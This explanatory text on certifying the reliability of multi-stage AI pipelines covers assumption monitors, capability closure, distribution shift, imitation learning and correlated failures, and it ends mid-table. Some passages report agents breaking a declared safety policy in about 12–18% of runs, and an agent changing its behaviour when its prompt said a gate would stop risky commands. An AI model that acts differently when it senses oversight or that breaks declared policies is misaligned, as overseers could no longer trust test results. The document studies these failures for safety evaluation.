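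The case study is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

Call the controller and the aircraft M, and call the safety property P. The weakest assumption is a condition A on the perception component such that, for every possible component N, M and N together satisfy P exactly when N satisfies A. It's "weakest" because it excludes only the behaviour that could lead to a violation. An algorithm finds it from a model of M with a finite number of states:

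1. Add an error state that the system enters when it violates P.
2. Work backwards and mark as errors all the states from which no estimate by the perception component can prevent a violation.
3. Remove the error states and the transitions into them. The remaining sequences of estimates are the ones that the assumption allows.

The resulting condition is much less strict than requiring accurate estimates. The coarsest model has three positions and three headings, so there are nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is well to the right and pointing right, three of the nine are safe, namely those that make the controller turn left. The network can therefore wrongly estimate the position as central, as long as it estimates the heading correctly.

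The assumptions are also small. In the coarsest model, which has three positions, M has 99 states and the assumption, which refers only to the network's estimates, has 7. With 101 positions, M has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The calculation took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

Nobody can prove that the network satisfies the assumption, because this would require a mathematical model of the camera, the light and everything else that affects the image. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead use the assumption as a monitor that stops the system when an estimate violates it. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, which the network is there to estimate, so it uses the version of the assumption that mentions only estimates. This version is stricter because it must keep the aircraft safe without information about its true position, and for some systems no assumption of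 this kind is sufficient.

In a probabilistic model, the monitored aircraft never violates either safety property. With the network's error rates taken from 11,108 images, the probability that the monitor stops the system approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though it rises much more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. With the monitor in place, the network's accuracy affects how often the aircraft stops but not whether it leaves the taxiway.

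The guarantee depends on how accurately the simplified model represents the controller and the aircraft. It also requires that stopping be safe, which it usually is on a taxiway but wouldn't be in flight. A document pipeline meets this requirement more easily because it can nearly always decline to answer.

If the user wants only the growth rate, the weakest assumption we need on extraction is that it returns two figures with the right ratio, such as 412 and 463 or 412,000 and 463,000. A developer could use this assumption to write a fairer test, which wouldn't penalise harmless errors in units. But a monitor couldn't check this assumption, because nobody knows the right ratio when the question arrives.

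### Checking each run

Another approach is to check the component's output for the current input and make no claim about other inputs. Kirsch's system does this when it translates a program from one language to another.

To check a translation, the system runs the original program in an interpreter for its own language and records the facts that the translation should preserve. It then runs the translated program and converts the facts recorded from that run back into the original language. Finally, it compares the two records step by step.

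In one case, a two-instruction RISC-V program jumped to an address with no instruction. The original halted at the next step, but the translated program didn't. The check reported which fact differed and at which step. This pointed to a fault in one translator, whose model covered the instructions but not what happens when an address has none.

Kirsch's Theorem 3.14 applies this to a whole route. If the check passes for every translation on the route, and neighbouring translations fit together, the route is faithful for this program, whatever grades the translations have. The proof is again an induction along the chain, but each step relies on a check that passed on the actual input, so the theorem doesn't need a guarantee for all inputs.

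The conclusion covers only that run, so a translator that passes the check on a thousand programs keeps the same permanent grade. A translation without a check gets no benefit. On the route from C, the system has no C interpreter to compare the compiler with, so the checked part begins with the compiler's output. Even where the checks pass, the user still has to trust the interpreters, the programs that convert results back, and the solver.

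Some answers are much easier to check than others. If the solver finds an input that makes a program fail, the system can convert that input back, run the program on it and check that it fails. This confirms the answer even if all the translators were faulty. But if the solver reports that no such input exists, no single run can confirm it. Similarly, in a document pipeline, a program can look up the passage behind the claim that a report mentions a lawsuit, but no single passage can confirm the claim that the report doesn't mention one.

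Per-run checks need an independent way to determine the component's correct output. A few lines of code can redo a calculation. Extraction can be checked only when the figures are also available from another source, such as a database of company accounts, and a developer who had that database for every company wouldn't need the extraction model.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Sometimes a program can't decide whether an assumption holds but can estimate how likely it is to hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this case. The method verifies a system under explicit assumptions, builds a monitor that gives a confidence between 0 and 1 for each assumption, and then combines the confidences. The system can use the combined confidence to decide when to switch to a backup controller or ask for human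 help.

The confidences are useful only if they are calibrated. For example, when a calibrated monitor gives a confidence of 0.8, the assumption holds 80% of the time. When two assumptions must both hold, a natural choice is to multiply their confidences. If one monitor gives 0.95 for "the passage is about the right firm" and another gives 0.90 for "the table is complete", the product is 0.855.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the product's average calibration error under these conditions:

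- The two monitors' own calibration errors never exceed e₁ and e₂.
- Once we know the combined confidence, learning whether one assumption holds tells us nothing about the other.
- Once we know a monitor's own confidence, the combined confidence tells us nothing more about its assumption.
- Knowing the combined confidence doesn't make either monitor's output more variable.

If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two monitors' outputs, the product's average error is at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and σ₁σ₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂. With standard deviations of 0.3 and calibration errors of 0.05, this bound is about 0.19. It would still be 0.09 if both monitors were perfectly calibrated, so calibrating each monitor separately doesn't guarantee that the product is calibrated.

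The condition about the two assumptions is the most likely to fail in a document pipeline. For example, a bad scan could both make retrieval choose the wrong firm and cut the table in half. Ruchkin and colleagues found conditional independence approximately true in their case studies, but warn that it may not be a cautious assumption when violations have a common cause.

A system can violate its assumptions and still be safe, so confidence in the assumptions is also different from confidence in safety. This matters less if the only concern is overconfidence. When the assumptions together imply safety, safety is at least as likely as the assumptions, so the monitor overstates safety by no more than it overstates the assumptions. But unless violations of the assumptions usually lead to failure, the monitor's confidence will be too low and it will raise many false alarms.

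The tests used a simulated car that has to climb a hill within 110 steps and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. For the car, the product's average calibration error in predicting safety was 0.129, compared with 0.285 and 0.241 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, it was 0.107, hardly better than the better single monitor's 0.111. In both tests, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in the confidence range where it was most overconfident.

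This approach gives a weaker guarantee than a fully structural one. The verified statement "if the assumptions hold, the system is safe" has no exceptions. But if the assumptions hold with probability 0.9, we can conclude only that the system is safe with probability at least 0.9, which is a behavioural guarantee.

### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Separate guarantees can all be true for every input and still say nothing useful about the system, if they are guarantees of the wrong property. The example of forbidden capabilities in *Safety is Non-Compositional* shows how. In the document pipeline, the three capabilities could be:

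- u₁: read unpublished accounts
- u₂: send email outside the company
- f: disclose unpublished accounts to outsiders

The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give the forbidden capability f. We get the closure of a set of capabilities by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure doesn't contain f.

Suppose retrieval has u₁ and the writing stage has u₂. The closure of {u₁} is just {u₁}, because the rule needs both capabilities, so retrieval is safe. The writing stage is safe for the same reason. But the closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two stages together are unsafe. Of the eight sets of capabilities, only {u₁}, {u₂} and the empty set are safe.

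More generally, removing capabilities from a safe set always leaves a safe set, but the union of two safe sets may be unsafe. The union can be unsafe only if some rule has more than one prerequisite. If each rule had a single prerequisite, we could trace any capability reachable from the union back to one starting capability, so it would already be reachable from the set that contains that starting capability.

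*Safety is Non-Compositional* applies existing mathematics to AI agents, and acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of privilege escalation for decades. It also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks involved a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that rules requiring a combination of capabilities are common in ordinary work with tools, but the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to something forbidden.

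Whether checks on separate components can guarantee safety depends on the property certified, so the paper's conclusion that they can't is too broad. "Unable to reach f alone" isn't closed under union, because two sets of capabilities can both have this property when their union doesn't. But a developer could certify a property that is closed under union, such as every agent's capabilities lying within one safe set S chosen in advance. Checking the agents one at a time then guarantees that the group is safe, because their combined capabilities also lie within S and every subset of a safe set is safe.

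Under this stricter check, S in the example can be {u₁} or {u₂} but not both. If the developer chooses {u₁}, the writing stage fails the check and loses its email permission, even though it would be harmless alone.

The example doesn't refute the sequential contract rule either, because a retrieval contract that assumed no later stage could send its output outside the company would be incompatible with a writing stage that can send email.

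*Safety is Non-Compositional* includes a criterion for groups of agents that is a good counterpoint to its own conclusion. Call a set of capabilities minimal unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one capability is removed. A group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. In the example, the minimal unsafe sets are {f} and {u₁, u₂}, and the two stages together have both u₁ and u₂. So a developer can decide whether the group is safe from information about the separate agents, provided they keep each agent's list of capabilities and not just a verdict of "safe".

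The paper suggests computing all the minimal unsafe sets in advance. There may be exponentially many of them, but a developer who wants to check one particular group doesn't need them. They can compute the closure of the group's combined capabilities, which the paper's own algorithm does in time proportional to the size of the rule list. (The paper also claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would make it intractable in general. This appears to be a mistake, since it takes only one closure for the set itself and one more for each capability removed from it.)

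A more serious limitation is that the criterion needs complete lists of capabilities and rules. Developers know which permissions they have granted, but not everything a language model can do with the text it receives. If an outsider can ask the document pipeline questions, the writing stage could disclose unpublished accounts in its answer, without sending an email. The closure would not include this disclosure unless somebody had written a rule for it.

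## What happens when a component was tested on different inputs from those the pipeline sends it?

An extraction model that is right on 98% of its test passages may be right on only 88% of the passages the pipeline sends it if the two sets differ moderately, and on none of them if the sets don't overlap. Most success rates depend on the test inputs in this way, but structural guarantees don't.

### Success rates that hold for every input

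By the chain rule of probability, the reliability of a pipeline with m stages is the product of the stages' success rates, each taken given that all the earlier stages succeeded. Now suppose that stage k succeeds with probability at least pₖ on every admissible input, whatever happened earlier in the run. The factor for stage k is then at least pₖ, because an average of numbers that are all at least pₖ can't be lower than pₖ. The pipeline's reliability is therefore at least

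p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

The product rule gives the same figure, but here it is a guaranteed minimum, and it holds even if the stages aren't independent.

The condition about earlier events is necessary. Suppose two stages use the same random number U between 0 and 1. Stage 1 fails when U is below 0.1, and stage 2 fails when U is between 0.1 and 0.2. Each stage succeeds 90% of the time on every input, but they succeed together only 80% of the time, which is below 0.9² = 81%.

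Learned components almost never have a guarantee that holds for every input. A model that always gives the same output for the same input has a success probability of either 0 or 1 on each input, so the only useful guarantee of this kind would be that it is always right. If such a model scores 90% on a test set, it always succeeds on 90% of those inputs and always fails on the rest. A model that samples its outputs can have intermediate probabilities, but its minimum over all inputs is close to zero if it reliably misreads even one kind of passage.

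Average success rates can't be multiplied in this way. *Raven* (2026), a paper on a system in which a host program assigns subtasks to several agents, gives a counterexample. Stage 1 succeeds only when a fair coin lands heads, and stage 2 succeeds only when the same toss lands tails. Each stage succeeds half the time, so the product is 25%, but the pipeline never succeeds. The same would happen if half the annual reports were scans, retrieval worked only on the digital ones and extraction worked only on the scans.

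### How far an average can fall

Let ε be a stage's failure rate on its test inputs. The stage's failure rate in the pipeline depends on how the distribution of its inputs there differs from the test distribution. Two standard methods limit how far that rate can rise above ε.

One bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. A stage's reliability can fall by at most the distance between its test distribution and its in-pipeline distribution. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving probability from some inputs to others. The total amount moved is the total variation distance, and each percentage point moved can add at most one percentage point of failures. At distance 0.1, a reliability of 0.98 therefore becomes 0.88 at worst, which happens if the stage fails on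 every input that gains probability and on none that lose it.

The other limit applies when no input is more than C times as frequent in the pipeline as in the test. The stage's failure rate in the pipeline is then at most Cε, because each input on which it fails contributes at most C times as much as it did in the test.

For example, suppose scanned tables make up 5% of the test inputs and 15% of the pipeline's inputs, and all other inputs become rarer in equal proportion. The distance is then 0.1 and C is 3, so both bounds apply.

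| Failure rate in the test | Bound from total variation | Bound from frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 2% | 12% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.001% | 10.001% | 0.003% |

The frequency bound is much better for rare failures. The total variation bound can never guarantee a failure rate below the distance between the two distributions, so a developer who needs fewer than one failure in 100,000 queries would have to show that the distributions are almost identical.

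Sometimes a developer knows C without measuring it. Suppose a router sends the hardest 10% of questions to a large model that the developer tested on the full set. No question is more than ten times as frequent among the routed questions as in the test, so C is 10. If the model failed on 2% of the test questions, it may fail on as many as 20% of the questions it receives from the router. This worst case is plausible because a good router picks out the questions that models get wrong.

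The frequency bound doesn't apply when the pipeline produces inputs that never occurred in the test, because no finite C exists. The developer can count those inputs separately and assume that the stage fails on all of them. If 4% of passages are of a new kind, C is 3 for the rest, and ε is 2%, then the failure rate is at most 4% + 3 × 2% = 10%.

For text, both the distance and C are very hard to measure, because nearly every passage is unique and two samples share hardly any inputs even when they come from the same distribution. A developer can show that the distance is large by training a classifier to tell test passages from pipeline passages. If the classifier is 55% accurate on equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 0.1. But if it does no better than chance, the distance may still be large, because a better classifier might tell them apart.

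More testing doesn't always compensate for a shift. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study how an organisation can use its existing logs to decide whether to approve a change to an AI agent. Where the logs don't show what the changed agent would do, the organisation restarts it from a saved copy of its environment. Suppose a share w of all runs needs a restart, and the results of these restarts are within total variation distance γ of live results. The estimated probability of harm is then wrong by at most wγ. If w is 40% and γ is 0.1, the error could be as large as 4 percentage points. An agent with a true harm rate of 22% is 3 points below a limit of 25%, so the possible error is larger than the margin. Zhao and colleagues prove that in such a case no number of restarts can reliably certify the agent, because a safe agent and an unsafe one could produce the same results.

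### Testing each stage on correct inputs

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing the test inputs well. In a series arrangement, every failed run has a first stage that failed. Let εₖ be stage k's failure rate on the inputs that it receives when all the earlier stages have succeeded. The chance that stage k is the first to fail is the chance that the earlier stages all succeeded, times εₖ, so it is at most εₖ. No run has two first failures. The chance of any failure is therefore at most

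ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ.

This is the same sum that gives the Fréchet floor, but each failure rate applies only to inputs produced when the earlier stages were correct. *Raven* proves this bound for chains of agents, counting each handoff as a separate step, and notes that the same failure rates also justify the slightly tighter product bound.

The argument doesn't depend on how a stage behaves on bad inputs. The developer doesn't need to know what extraction does with a passage about the wrong firm, because the sum already counts that run as a failure.

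Instead of collecting such inputs from the real pipeline, the developer can write a correct input by hand for every question and test each stage on those. This works if each stage has exactly one correct output per question. Suppose that, on some question, every stage succeeds on its handwritten input. When the pipeline runs on that question, retrieval returns the one correct passage, which is exactly what the developer gave to extraction in the test, and so on down the chain. The pipeline can therefore fail only on questions where at least one stage failed its test, and the sum of the failure rates is again an upper limit. (For a stage that samples its outputs at random, the argument needs a fresh sample that doesn't depend on earlier stages.)

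The argument fails if a stage has several correct outputs. Retrieval might correctly return a press release when the developer's handwritten passage came from the annual report. Extraction wasn't tested on the press release and may misread it. Calculation is much less likely to receive a correct input that differs from the tested one, because extraction's output format is fixed.

*Raven* sets two further conditions for applying a test of one agent to the whole workflow. First, given what the host can see and that all earlier steps succeeded, the agent's situation must follow one of the distributions the test covered. Second, the agent must behave in that situation as it did in the test. "Situation" includes relevant facts the host doesn't record. Suppose the host sends long reports to one extraction model and short reports to another, and the test records don't include length. Both models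 may then fail at different rates than they did in the test, even though nothing in the records has changed.

Replacing one component can violate these conditions for the others, and *Raven* points out that the situations an agent meets may depend on the whole assignment of agents to steps. When Zhao and colleagues reran a new model on logged inputs, for example, it reproduced none of 99 recorded episodes, while the old model reproduced all of them. Once the new model departed from a recorded episode, the rest of that episode's log was no longer evidence about the new system.

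The host can also choose an invalid plan. If it finds a valid plan with probability 95%, and the error rates in any valid plan add up to at most 10%, *Raven*'s lower bound on the whole system's success probability is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The paper's experiments compare the host's plans with reference plans and test the specialist agents separately. They don't measure the quantities in the bound, and *Raven* acknowledges that average success rates don't establish its theorem's conditions.

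### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning have studied the same problem for longer. An imitation learner watches an expert, such as a human driver, and learns to choose the same action in each situation. Its developer measures how often it disagrees with the expert, but only on recorded situations that the expert's own actions led to. Once the learner makes a mistake, it may enter situations the expert never encountered.

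Suppose each run has T steps, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's runs. By the first-failure argument, the learner departs from the expert at some point in a run with probability at most Tε. After that it might make a mistake at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved this bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 expected mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes.

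The square comes from counting every mistake separately. If all that matters is whether the whole run succeeds, the limit is Tε, or 10% in this example. This lower limit applies to a document pipeline whose users judge only the final answer.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger to prevent this compounding. The learner drives, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on these corrections along with the earlier data. After several rounds, ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself produces, so the expected number of mistakes in a run is Tε. The learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards.

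This bound is linear in T only if an expert is available to label the new situations, some policy that the learner can represent does well on the combined data, and u does not grow with T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, as when a car leaves the road, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again proportional to T². The equivalent of DAgger for the document pipeline would be to collect the passages that retrieval actually returns, including the bad ones, and have people record what extraction should do with each, such as rejecting a passage about the wrong firm.

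*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from recorded demonstrations alone can do better than the T² bound suggests. A simple case explains why. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the expert's policy is one of N candidates, and the learner picks a candidate that matches all n recorded runs. Treating each whole run as one training example gives the following bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a new run is at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n.

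This formula doesn't depend on the length of the run. With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 5%, the limit is 1.7%. If only the success of the whole run matters, 1.7% is also the limit on the extra failure rate. If every step can add a loss, the extra loss grows in proportion to T, which is as good as the usual result for DAgger. Foster and colleagues extended this kind of result to much more general learners, including neural networks. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidates, corrections from an expert can't improve on this result in general.

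This is consistent with the earlier bound, because Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given. A longer run also gives the learner more steps to learn from, which can lower that rate.

The improvement depends on using one policy for all the steps. If every step has its own model with N candidates, there are Nᵀ combinations, and the logarithm of that number is T × ln N, so the length comes back into the formula. A pipeline of separately trained stages is in this position. (Language models in long runs may also be disturbed by the sight of their own earlier errors, which is a separate effect.)

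### What evidence about a component must satisfy

A developer often has results from testing a component on its own and wants to know whether they apply in the pipeline. Zhao and colleagues list three conditions for the results to apply in Proposition G.1.1. They describe the component's situation by a state S, which covers everything that agents share, such as files or memory.

- The developer knows how often each state occurs in the composed system.
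- In any given state, the component behaves the same way alone as in the composed system.
- Every state that occurs in the composed system also occurred in the separate tests.

If all three hold, the developer can calculate the component's failure rate in the pipeline by weighting its failure rate in each state by how often the pipeline produces that state. For example, if extraction is right on 98% of complete tables and 60% of tables cut in half, and 5% of the test tables are cut, its accuracy on the test is 96.1%. If 25% of the tables that retrieval returns are cut, its accuracy in the pipeline is 88.5%.

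If some states never occurred in the tests, the component's reliability can only be given as a range, whose width equals the share of the pipeline's inputs in those states. Suppose the mix is instead 71% complete tables, 25% cut ones and 4% scans, and the developer never tested scans. Extraction's reliability then lies somewhere between 84.6% and 88.6%. The range can't be narrower unless the developer assumes something about scans.

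If the component behaves differently in the two settings, the separate tests place no limit on its failure rate in the pipeline. The condition that it behaves the same in both is probably the hardest to check, because it depends on the state including everything that affects the component's behavior. For example, the cut tables in the test may have lost their last rows, while retrieval may tend to remove the row with the years. Both kinds of table count as "cut in half", but the 60% applies only to the kind in the test.

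In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one agent worked in a file system for up to seven steps, and then a second agent, which hadn't seen the first agent's conversation, continued for up to eight. The second agent broke a declared safety policy in 17.8% of runs when it started from a clean workspace, 11.5% in live relays, and just under 12% when it started from saved handoffs. The clean test overstated the risk in this case, so developers can't assume that components always look safer in separate tests than in actual use. The experiment used two copies of one agent in one setting, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference usually is.

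The state may also have to include signs that the component is being tested. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues told an agent in its prompt that a gate would stop risky commands. The agent's runs then ended early more often than predicted from the logs of agents without this notice. If an agent responds to such signs, test results apply only when the same signs are present as in the test.

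Similar conditions apply to guarantees about cost. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of algorithms that use fallible predictions, considers components with competitive ratios. A component has a ratio of 1.2 if its expected cost is at most 1.2 times the lowest possible cost on the input it received. The survey presents two sets of sufficient conditions as elementary inequalities.

In the additive case, the system's cost is the sum of its components' costs. Suppose retrieval has a ratio of 1.5 and extraction has a ratio of 1.2. If the lowest possible cost of the whole system is always at least 80% of the sum of the stages' lowest costs on the inputs they receive, the system's ratio is at most 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9. Without such a comparison, the component ratios don't limit the system's ratio, because a better plan for the whole system might have avoided most of the work. The component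 ratios must also hold given everything that happened earlier in the run.

In the cascaded case, only the last stage's cost counts, but the earlier stages determine how hard its input is. The developer needs a factor for each handoff that limits how much higher the lowest possible cost can be after the handoff than before it. If the three handoffs in the document pipeline have factors of 2, 1.5 and 1, and the last stage has a ratio of 1.2, the final cost is at most 1.2 × 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3.6 times the lowest possible cost for the first stage's input. The earlier stages' own ratios don't appear in this formula. Retrieval could be optimal by its own measure and still hand over 300 pages when one would have been enough. (The survey also has a condition for errors that are distances, which depends on the gain of each handoff.)

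When a developer has some data from the new setting, it is possible to estimate how likely an old guarantee is to apply. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do this for systems that steer by camera. Their method has three steps:

1. Use recorded runs to build a set of possible models of the system. In these models, each probability is known only to lie within an interval.
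2. Verify that every model in the set is safe with probability at least 1 − β.
3. Use runs from the new environment to compute the probability, 1 − γ, that the system there matches a model in the set.

The result is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. If γ is 0.1 and β is 0.02, the overall probability of safety is at least 0.9 × 0.98 = 88.2%. Wider intervals make the new environment more likely to match but may lower the probability of safety that the developer can verify. As with monitors of assumptions, the figure may be pessimistic.

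This method needs a known controller, known physics and runs with records of both the system's true state and the model's estimate of it. For extraction, the equivalent of those runs would be labelled passages from the real pipeline. A developer with enough of those could measure extraction's reliability again instead of using this method. The method is more useful when the rest of the system takes a lot of work to verify, because the developer can keep the old verification and check only whether the new data fit it.

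### Certificates that hold only one at a time

A guarantee that covers every input in some range can fail in the same way if it assumes that nothing else changes. For example, the algorithms in *CASP* (2026) shrink an optimisation problem by deleting options, and each deletion has a certificate that at least one best solution survives. Two deletions can each keep a best solution when applied separately to the original problem, but remove every best solution when applied together.

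Suppose the archive contains an annual report as both a PDF and a web page. One filter removes web pages that have a PDF copy, and another removes PDFs that have a web copy. Each filter is safe alone, but if both run on the original list, they delete both copies. If the second filter instead runs on the first one's output, it finds no duplicate and keeps the PDF. *CASP* therefore rechecks each certificate on the problem that the previous deletion left. Deletions that preserve every best solution don't need this check, so the algorithm can apply them together.

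*CAGE* (2026) proves a related result about AI agents that use tools. An agent might read text that somebody has tampered with and also receive a number that is slightly wrong. An action can be safe under every allowed change to the text alone and every allowed error in the number alone, but unsafe when both occur.

For example, suppose an agent may approve invoices of up to £100. An invoice is listed at £88, but that figure could be wrong by up to £5, and a change to the text could lower the correct limit by £10. If only the figure is wrong, the amount is at most £93, which is within the £100 limit. If only the limit changes, it falls to £90, which still covers £88. But if both happen, the agent may approve £93 against a limit of £90. This problem affects every invoice above £85 and up to £90. Similarly, a developer who tests extraction with unusual passages but normal questions, and then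 with unusual questions but normal passages, can miss failures that occur only when both are unusual.

### Can tests of the parts certify new combinations?

In *When Does Composition Compose?* (ICML 2026), Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry claim a stronger result for a single model that has to understand new combinations of familiar concepts. They define compositional faithfulness as how accurately the model's internal way of combining concepts mirrors the true structure of the task. From this they derive a "certifiable safety radius computable without observing any novel compositions".

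Such a certificate has to assume something about how the parts combine. Suppose a model correctly interprets "operating profit" and "adjusted revenue". One firm excludes restructuring costs from its adjusted operating profit, and another includes them. The data on the separate terms could be identical for both firms, so those data can't show which reading is right. A certificate that covers one firm's usage must therefore assume that firm's rule.

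*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) makes this assumption explicit. It describes each item of data as the outputs of several component functions, joined by a composition function. If the composition function is known, understanding the basic elements is enough to understand all their combinations.

Karuturi and colleagues report tests on several standard datasets. Three of these, SCAN, COGS and CFQ, consist of sentences that researchers generated from fixed rules, so the rule for combining the parts holds for new combinations by design. They also used HotpotQA, whose questions people wrote, and audited two language models with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. Success on these datasets would support the method for tasks with a stable rule of combination, but it would not show that the method can certify a pipeline of separate models, where the rule would have to include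 how extraction responds to each kind of passage that retrieval returns.

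## Do learned components fail together, and does that help or harm the system?

A pipeline's reliability depends on whether its components fail on the same questions, even if a developer has tested each component on the inputs it receives in the pipeline. Learned components usually do fail on the same questions, which makes a series system more reliable than the product rule predicts but a redundant system less reliable.

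### The sign of the error

Let X₁ be 1 when component 1 succeeds and 0 when it fails, and define X₂ in the same way for component 2. Their averages are the reliabilities p₁ and p₂. The covariance of X₁ and X₂ is the average of X₁X₂ minus p₁p₂. Since X₁X₂ equals 1 exactly when both components succeed, its average is the probability of joint success, so

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + Cov(X₁, X₂).

The failure indicators 1 − X₁ and 1 − X₂ have the same covariance, because both signs flip. Therefore

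P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + Cov(X₁, X₂).

Positive dependence, meaning a covariance above zero, adds the same number of percentage points to joint success and to joint failure. A series system needs joint success, so the product rule underestimates its reliability. A redundant pair fails only when both components fail, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often the pair fails.

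Wrongly assuming independence misstates the failure rate by the same number of percentage points for two components in series as for a redundant pair, but the relative error is usually much larger for the redundant pair. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, gives an example with two stages that each fail 5% of the time and whose failures have a correlation of 0.298. In series, they fail on 8.3% of inputs instead of the 9.75% that independence predicts. As a redundant pair, they fail on 1.67% instead of 0.25%, which is almost seven times as often.

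Bhardwaj and colleagues prove both results, but they sometimes describe the series case backwards. In one hypothesis, they call the product "anti-conservative" for a chain of two agents, although they predict that the chain will do better than the product.

The signs are reliable only if p₁ and p₂ are in-pipeline reliabilities. Suppose retrieval is right on 90% of questions, and extraction is right on 95% of good passages and on none of the bad ones. In the pipeline, extraction is then right on 85.5% of questions, and both stages are right on those same questions. Multiplying the in-pipeline figures, 90% and 85.5%, gives 77.0%, which is too low. But if the developer had tested extraction on clean, hand-picked passages and got 99%, the product would be 89.1%, which is too high even though the dependence is still positive.

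In a chain of three or more stages, the product of the stages' success rates can overestimate the chain's reliability even when every pair of stages is positively correlated. Li constructs a three-stage chain with this property that fails 96% of the time, compared with 87.5% under independence. These figures arise if all three stages fail together on 27% of questions and each fails alone on another 23%. Each stage then fails half the time, and any two fail together on 27% of questions, slightly more than the 25% that independence predicts. But at least one stage fails on 27% + 3 × 23% = 96% of questions.

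A formula in Bhardwaj and colleagues implies that, for longer chains, multiplying the stages' success rates underestimates the chain's success rate if each stage's success has positive covariance with the joint success of all later stages. This is true, for example, if harder questions make every stage more likely to fail and nothing else connects the stages.

### Dependence without contact

Components can fail together without exchanging any information or sharing any training data. It's enough that the same questions are hard for both.

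Suppose two extraction models read the same documents, half of them easy and half hard. Both models read every easy document correctly, and each reads 80% of the hard ones correctly, so each is right on 90% of all documents. Their errors are independent within the hard half, so both fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of hard documents, or 2% of all documents. If their errors were independent across all documents, both would fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

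This happens because one model's failure is evidence that the document is hard, which raises the other model's chance of failing from 10% to 20%.

More generally, suppose each component fails on a given question with probability f, and the two failures are independent once the question is fixed. The probability that both fail is then the average of f² over questions, which equals the square of the average of f plus the variance of f. The covariance between the failures is therefore the variance of f. In the example, f is 0 on half the documents and 0.2 on the rest, so its variance is 0.01, which is the extra percentage point. The variance is zero only if every question is equally hard.

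When two components tend to fail on different questions, the covariance is that of their separate failure rates across questions, and it can be negative. A model that fails more often on scans and another that fails more often on long tables could work better as a redundant pair than if their failures were independent. For the same reason, they would work worse in series.

Shared difficulty also limits how much adding components helps. In the example, three models all fail on 0.4% of documents instead of 0.1%, and each further model divides the joint failure rate by five instead of ten. If 10% of the documents were unreadable and the rest were easy, each model would still be 90% reliable, but all of them would fail on the same 10%, however many were added.

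*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in a multiple-choice benchmark, that all 37 of its language models got wrong. Even if each model missed 60% of the questions, independence would predict fewer than 0.0001 such questions in the whole benchmark. (Some of the 160 may have a wrong answer in the key, which would also make every good model "fail" together.)

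In the best-known experiment on this subject, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs from one specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million inputs and found that programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This showed that writing programs separately doesn't make their failures independent, which mattered because engineers had hoped such programs could check each other by voting.

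A developer who can tell easy questions from hard ones can correct for shared difficulty. They measure each stage separately on each kind of question, multiply the stages' reliabilities within each kind, and average the results. For two stages with the reliabilities above, this gives the exact figure, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 82%, whereas multiplying the overall reliabilities gives 81%. But the developer may not have noticed every kind of difficulty.

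### Two copies of one model

A 2026 preprint by Bhardwaj and colleagues reports the largest direct test of shared failure in chains of language-model agents. They set out to test condition C5, the independence assumption behind their product bound. Under C5, after a good handoff, agent B's chance of meeting its contract doesn't depend on whether agent A met its own.

The main experiment had 18,000 retail and financial missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. In each mission, one agent handed its work to another. Ordinary code scored every result, so no model's judgement could make the scores correlate. The first agent was always mistral-small-24b, a mid-sized open model. The second was another copy of it, a smaller model from the same vendor (ministral-8b), or a model from a different vendor (gemma-3-12b-it). Each pairing had 6,000 missions.

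| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
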